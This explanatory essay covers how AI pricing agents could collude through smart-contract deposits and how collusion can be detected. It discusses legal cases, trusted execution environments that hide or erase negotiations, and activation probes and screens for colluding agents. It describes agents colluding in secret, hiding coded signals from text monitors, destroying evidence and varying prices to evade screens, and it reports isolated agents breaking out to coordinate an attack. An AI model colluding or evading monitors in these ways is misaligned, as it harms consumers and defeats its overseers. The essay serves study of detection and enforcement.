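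In an example with invented numbers, two sellers have customers in four weeks out of five. In those weeks, each earns 10 if both charge the high price, but a seller that undercuts the other takes every customer and earns almost 20. During a price war, neither earns anything.

Without shared records, the sellers have to treat an empty week as if somebody had cheated, since otherwise nothing would deter cheating. Even if their price wars last only as long as deterrence requires, each seller averages 6 a week. With shared records, they need a price war only after actual undercutting, and each averages 8. Shared records also make collusion possible between sellers that are less likely to meet again, because the chance of another week has to be at least 56 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without them.

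Cong and He found that smart contracts can also increase competition. A newcomer that nobody trusts can promise an automatic refund if the goods don't arrive, which helps it win customers from established sellers. A blockchain can therefore raise or lower prices.

They propose separating the businesses that use a blockchain from those that keep its records. This could work on a private blockchain, such as one that tracks shipments for an industry. On a public blockchain it would achieve little unless the transactions were encrypted, because sellers can read the records without maintaining them. Separation also would not stop sellers from revealing their sales to each other, which an escrow contract could require.

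### Leaving the cartel

Schrepel notes that a smart contract can expel a colluder that deviates and also manage a company's voluntary exit. The deposit scheme from the first section has no exit clause, so if seller A's owner discovers the deal and unilaterally lowers A's price, A's deposit goes to B. The risk of losing the deposit would not legally excuse staying in the cartel.

An authority can solve this without changing the contract. If it orders both sellers to lower their prices on the same day, the two payments cancel out and neither seller loses anything. If A has already left the cartel, a court with power over B can order B to give the money back.

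Leniency programmes encourage companies to leave a cartel by offering immunity to the first one that reports it. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a European truck cartel that was fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

An escrow could discourage such reports, but the deposits would have to be much larger than those that deter undercutting. Immunity would have been worth about 120 million euros to MAN on average if it had seen a one in ten chance that somebody else would expose the cartel, and the full 1.2 billion if exposure had seemed certain. To keep MAN quiet, the escrow would have had to hold more than the value of immunity minus whatever MAN expected to earn if the cartel continued. The informer schemes in the previous section were easier to defeat because their rewards came only from the agents' own deposits.

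### The Tornado Cash ruling

Two recent US cases, neither involving a cartel, tested how far existing law reaches on a blockchain. One concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that helps people hide where their cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit equal amounts in a pool and later withdraw them to different accounts, so an observer cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers, among others, had used it to launder money.

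In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, six users of a cryptocurrency mixer sued over the sanctions on it. The sanctions law allowed the government to block foreigners' "property". Writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Willett (2024) distinguished between mutable contracts, which somebody can still change, and immutable ones. The mixer's developers had given up control of its pool contracts in a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and the court held that these immutable contracts were not property. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, explain that the court reached this conclusion because nobody can own the contracts or exclude anyone else from using them.

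A lower court had reached the opposite conclusion. It found that Tornado Cash's governing organisation had an interest in the contracts because they brought in revenue, according to the law firm BCLP's analysis, *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. BCLP notes that the appeals ruling may not protect contracts that somebody still controls. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

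The ruling would give a cartel little protection. It interprets one sanctions law and is binding precedent only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A competition authority can also fine the companies that used a contract without having to block the contract itself. US prosecutors likewise charged two of Tornado Cash's developers with money laundering, separately from the sanctions. The ruling does confirm that an immutable contract has no operator whom a court could order to switch it off.

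### The validator who tricked the bots

The other case arose from the attack on sandwich bots in April 2023. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who ran a validator, lured the bots with trades that looked profitable. They then exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, the software that connects most validators with block builders, to replace the bots' transactions. Prosecutors put their gain at $25 million. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property.

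A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found no evidence of one. In her ruling, which Toon quotes, she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She also noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, the government cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

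The judge said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws the prosecutors had not used. Her reasoning would not help the two price-fixing sellers much, because a cartel is illegal even if nobody lies and the market has no rules of its own. It matters more when a single party exploits the system, such as a block producer that takes a bribe to leave out a proof of undercutting. The prosecutors had argued in effect that validators have a duty to behave honestly, and the acquittal makes that argument harder to use against such a producer.

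### What a public ledger shows

An investigator who finds the sellers' contract on Ethereum can see the deposits, the accounts involved and, if the code is readable, the terms. The sellers cannot destroy this evidence as they could papers or emails.

The accounts do not carry the sellers' names, but Willett notes in his opinion that once somebody matches one account to a person, the ledger reveals that person's other transactions too. An exchange that converts the cryptocurrency into dollars may know who the customer is. The sellers can make themselves harder to identify by using a new account for each deal and first sending the money through a service like Tornado Cash. Such a service works best when many other people are moving the same amount at the same time.

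A price-fixing contract reveals more than a simple payment because it has to identify the shops whose prices it checks, even when the depositors are hidden. But a shop's name in the code does not prove that the shop agreed to anything, since a competitor could deploy a contract that names the shop to frame it. An investigator would need further evidence, such as a signature from an account the shop is known to use.

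### Contracts that run in the dark

The sellers could avoid publishing code by running their agreement inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed area of a processor described earlier. The TEE would hold the keys to an account containing both deposits and check the prices itself. Each seller could verify which program the TEE was running before paying in. On the blockchain, the deposits would look like two ordinary payments to an ordinary account.

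In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a similar scheme for buying votes, which they called a "Dark DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group run through smart contracts, often by a vote of token holders. In a Dark DAO, a TEE checks that members have voted as the buyer wanted and pays them. Outsiders can't tell how many people have joined or how much money is involved, and the scheme can hide this even from its creator.

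Colluding agents could also use TEEs to destroy the evidence of how they reached a deal. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can commit to forgetting what they learn, for example by negotiating inside a TEE that then deletes the conversation. The uses they have in mind are legitimate, such as letting a buyer inspect information without keeping it if the sale falls through. If two colluding agents used the same method, neither could later inform on the other or give an authority a record of the negotiation, and their owners might truthfully say that they had never seen the terms.

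This would not require much extra computing power. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which running a language model in protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed it by less than 7 per cent. But the concealment is not perfect, because researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by observing their timing and memory use. Unlike an ordinary smart contract, a TEE also depends on a single operator, who can switch the machine off and leave the deposits inaccessible.

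### Screens for suspicious prices

If investigators cannot see the contract, they can still examine the prices. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators routinely screen bids for warning signs, such as prices that cluster together or suppliers that withhold capacity at the same time. In public procurement, machine-learning models can distinguish collusive tenders from competitive ones using the spread of the bids and whether the winners take turns. Some models trained in one country also work in others, and some can detect a cartel that includes only some of the bidders.

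A screen can flag suspicious prices but cannot show whether they come from an agreement. Agents built on the same language model may choose similar prices because they reason alike. In a new market, it may be unclear what competitive prices would look like. Colluding agents could also learn to vary their prices enough to avoid being flagged. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend using screens to decide where to audit, and adding some random audits that agents cannot predict.

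Screens of blockchain activity have the same limitation. The rule that flagged three searcher-builder pairs on Ethereum could not distinguish collusion from common ownership. Tran and Yu's enforcement test gives stronger evidence because it shows whether an agent would punish a price cut, but the investigator needs copies of the agents to run it.

### Reading collusion from inside the models

Some researchers are trying to detect collusion from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. As a recent example of why this might be needed, Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. Some 700 of them then coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

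*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called NARCBench. In its main part, four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two of them receive a private channel and instructions to push through the worse option unnoticed. The team used these runs to train a probe, a simple classifier that scores how closely each agent's activations resemble a colluder's.

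The monitor then has to combine the agents' scores, because the colluders have not been identified. One method takes the highest score in the group. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, the result is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, which suggests that two of them differ from the other two. This method assumes that the number of colluders is known in advance. No method worked best on every task.

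Blackjack was the hardest test for monitors that read only the text. One agent counted cards and told a partner when to bet more, using a code they had invented beforehand and hidden in ordinary table talk. According to Oxford Engineering, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including all the honest ones, when asked to look for suspicious behaviour. In another test by Rose and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet model that had seen a few examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

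The probes did far better, even though they had been trained only on committee discussions. Their accuracy is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding game scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best method scored between 0.99 and 1 on each of the four open-weight models tested. However, there were only 20 honest games, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could wrongly flag up to about 14 per cent of honest games in general.

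Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had begun to collude without being instructed to. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the text would have found little evidence of it, and the probes worked only partly.

### Do the probes detect a decision or an instruction?

In NARCBench, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse.

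The published type of probe could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe to separate the two groups. Its AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. A second detector, which looks for agents with abnormal activations, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

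They also found that the timing of a test can inflate its results. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it, when a warning would have been most useful.

Two further experiments were more encouraging and suggest that some trace of a decision or goal exists inside the model. In one, all the agents received the same instructions and could choose whether to collude. A probe trained on their choices separated those that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. In the other, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the models' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it, and the probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995.

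The probe trained on free choices is still a weak alarm. At a threshold that allows 1 per cent false alarms, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations were collusive, it would find four or five and raise about 100 false alarms. Reading the public discussion would be worse. In 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued openly for the target before the vote, and at the same false-alarm rate the best reader of the agents' public positions caught only 5 per cent of attempts.

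Detecting the instruction would be enough to catch a company that told its agents to fix prices, but that company controls the agents and is unlikely to install the probe or report the result. An honest operator would want to catch agents that collude on their own initiative, but the probes are worse at detecting this. None of these tests involved a deposit contract.

### Making collusion harder and proof easier

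Idowu and colleagues compare the tools that authorities use against human cartels with possible measures for AI agents. They cover rewards for informers, statistical screens, penalties, market design and governance. A platform could respond to collusion by first removing an agent's access to private messaging or certain tools, then suspending it, and finally banning it. The most useful step against an escrow cartel would be to block the agent's wallet from sending money to unapproved contracts.

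Platforms can make it harder for colluders to check on each other by using sealed bids, delaying information about rivals' prices or publishing only averages. Idowu and colleagues cite a case in which the European Commission got container-shipping companies to stop announcing price increases they had not committed to. If only a seller's own customers could see its prices, an escrow contract would need those customers or the seller to report them. But hiding prices would also make them harder for customers and investigators to compare.

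Another suggestion is to change the agents' identifiers regularly so that they cannot form lasting partnerships. That could disrupt tacit collusion, which depends on agents recognising each other. It would do less against escrow, because a deposit can bind strangers, and it could make the agents' history harder for investigators to follow.

In some public tenders, bidders must certify that they have not consulted their competitors. A trading platform could similarly require each operator to declare that its agent has no contract that depends on a rival's prices. If the declaration were false, prosecutors could point to a lie, which they could not do in the case against the Peraire-Bueno brothers. The declaration would have to cover what the agent has done as well as what the operator knows, because otherwise an operator could comply by never checking what its agent had done.

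The measures differ in who can carry them out.

| Measure | Access needed | How colluders could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for contracts that reward high prices | Public ledger | Run the agreement in a TEE or on a private blockchain |
| Match accounts to companies | Public ledger and exchanges' customer records | Use new accounts and mix the money with other people's |
| Screen prices | Market data | Vary prices enough to look competitive |
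| Test whether agents punish a price cut | Working copies of the agents | Refuse to supply them, or replace the agents first |
| Use probes | The models' activations | Run the models privately |
| Read instructions, messages and memory | The operator's logs | Keep no logs, or negotiate in a TEE |
| Offer leniency | A colluder with evidence | Demand a large deposit, or delete the evidence |

Authorities can compel companies to hand over logs and models, but they first need grounds for suspicion, which will often come from the ledger, the prices or an informer. The developer of a closed model runs it for its customers, so if both sellers' agents used the same developer's model, that developer could in principle probe the two agents together. However, it would be monitoring its own customers and might not know that they were competitors. If the sellers ran open-weight models on their own computers,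 no outsider could probe the agents without the sellers' cooperation or a court order.
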